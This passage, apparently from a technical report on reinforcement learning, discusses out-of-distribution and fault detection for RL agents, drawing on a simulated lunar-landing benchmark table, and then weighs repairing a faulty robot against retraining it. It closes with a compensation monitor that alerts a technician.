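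In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine disturbances in a simulated lunar landing. They trained a policy with deep Q-learning, froze it and fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights. Each test flight lasted up to 500 steps, with a disturbance starting at step 166. One disturbance was a gradual drift, which multiplied every change in the lander's state by a factor that grew for 200 steps and then stayed constant.

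The table shows the detector that best separated disturbed from normal flights. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector's own alarm, and a flight without an alarm counts as 334 steps. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps that the detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps.

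| Disturbance | Best detector | Accuracy | Delay | False alarms | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Delayed readings | World-model error | 0.697 | 322.8 | 84.6% | 72.6 |
| Stuck actuator | Density of usual states | 0.919 | 45.3 | 50.9% | 32.1 |
| Sudden change in dynamics | World-model error | 0.927 | 297.3 | 17.0% | 26.9 |
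| Gradual drift | World-model error | 0.869 | 326.1 | 48.7% | 81.3 |
| Changed dynamics for one command | World-model error | 0.636 | 334.0 | 87.6% | 145.9 |

World-model error was the most accurate detector of gradual drift but hardly ever raised an alarm in time. Its threshold was the highest error found in normal validation data, so the error from most of the drift stayed below it. A lower threshold would trigger alarms sooner, but one low enough to catch 95% of the disturbed steps would also flag almost half of the normal ones. The fastest detector, which tracks statistics of recent readings, took 81 steps and had an accuracy of 0.799. CUSUM's accuracy averaged 0.495 over all the disturbances, which is no better than chance, although the method should suit gradual changes.

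The benchmark also shows that normal behaviour can easily look like a change. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared the disturbed part of each flight with the part before it. But it also scored 0.812 on flights with no disturbance, because the end of a landing differs from the beginning. When they compared disturbed flights with normal flights at the same time steps, the score fell to 0.539.

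Detecting a fault is also different from identifying it. The best detector of the stuck actuator responded to the lander drifting into unusual states, which a gust of wind could also cause. It never compared the commands with what the engines did. Mittag and colleagues also distinguish detection from identification.

The near-perfect result for sensor noise probably overstates how easy sensor faults are to detect. The experimenters added the noise to recordings of normal flights, so the policy never reacted to the bad readings. All the results also come from one task and one frozen policy. A learning agent would keep changing which states it visits, which could cause more false alarms. The 200 steps are also a very short period compared with the months over which hardware can wear.

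### Repair or retraining

Retraining is the wrong response to some faults. Shanghai AI Laboratory gives the example of a robot that opens vials. If its camera mount comes loose, somebody should repair and recalibrate it. If the robot sees a new type of cap correctly but keeps failing to open it, more training may be justified. Retraining after every deviation could teach the policy to compensate for a machine that is getting worse.

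Compensation can hide a fault until it is serious. If the ramp-climbing robot described earlier kept its speed by increasing its commands, an operator who watched only its speed would see nothing wrong until the motor had lost half its force. On the rail, an agent that had learned to command 12.5 instead of 10 would overshoot by 25% if a technician fitted a new motor or an operator copied its policy to a healthy robot.

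The opposing view is that an agent only needs to adapt, whatever the cause of the change. If the reward correctly measures the true position, the agent on the rail can learn to hold the reading at 8 with the weak sensor and at 10 with the weak motor, without knowing which part failed. Vicco Zarate and Vicco describe an earlier method, Intelligent Trial and Error, in which a damaged robot finds a working gait within minutes by trying behaviours stored in advance. A drop in performance is enough to start the search. The adaptation score proposed by Wibowo and colleagues also measures recovery without requiring knowledge of the cause.

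An agent may often need only to recognise familiar conditions, without knowing which source has changed. In Vicco Zarate and Vicco's CartPole tests, an agent with an archive of old policies succeeded in 58.9% of test episodes, and in 83.2% when it could also detect which physics it was facing. It did not need to know whether gravity or the pole had changed. Detection also gave the agent a larger archive and reset some of its statistics after each change, so recognition may not account for the whole gain.

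Adapting without diagnosing the fault is safest when the reward doesn't depend on the faulty part and nobody can reach the machine to repair it. If the reward is calculated from a faulty sensor, the agent learns to move to the wrong position. The agent also needs the right diagnosis to reuse old data. Suppose an old record shows that a command of 10 moved the robot from 0 to 10 and earned the full reward, but the same command now gives a reading of 8. An agent that suspects the sensor would change the final reading in the record to 8, while one that suspects the motor would change the command to 12.5. Both corrected records predict future readings correctly, but they assign the full reward to different readings, only one of which is right.

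If people can reach a robot, it can adapt to keep working while a monitor checks whether it needs repair. The monitor could track how much the robot has to compensate and call a technician when it needs commands more than 20% larger than before to produce the same change in its readings. On the rail, this would happen once either gain fell below about 0.83. The monitor would not show which part had failed, but the technician could find out with a tape measure.
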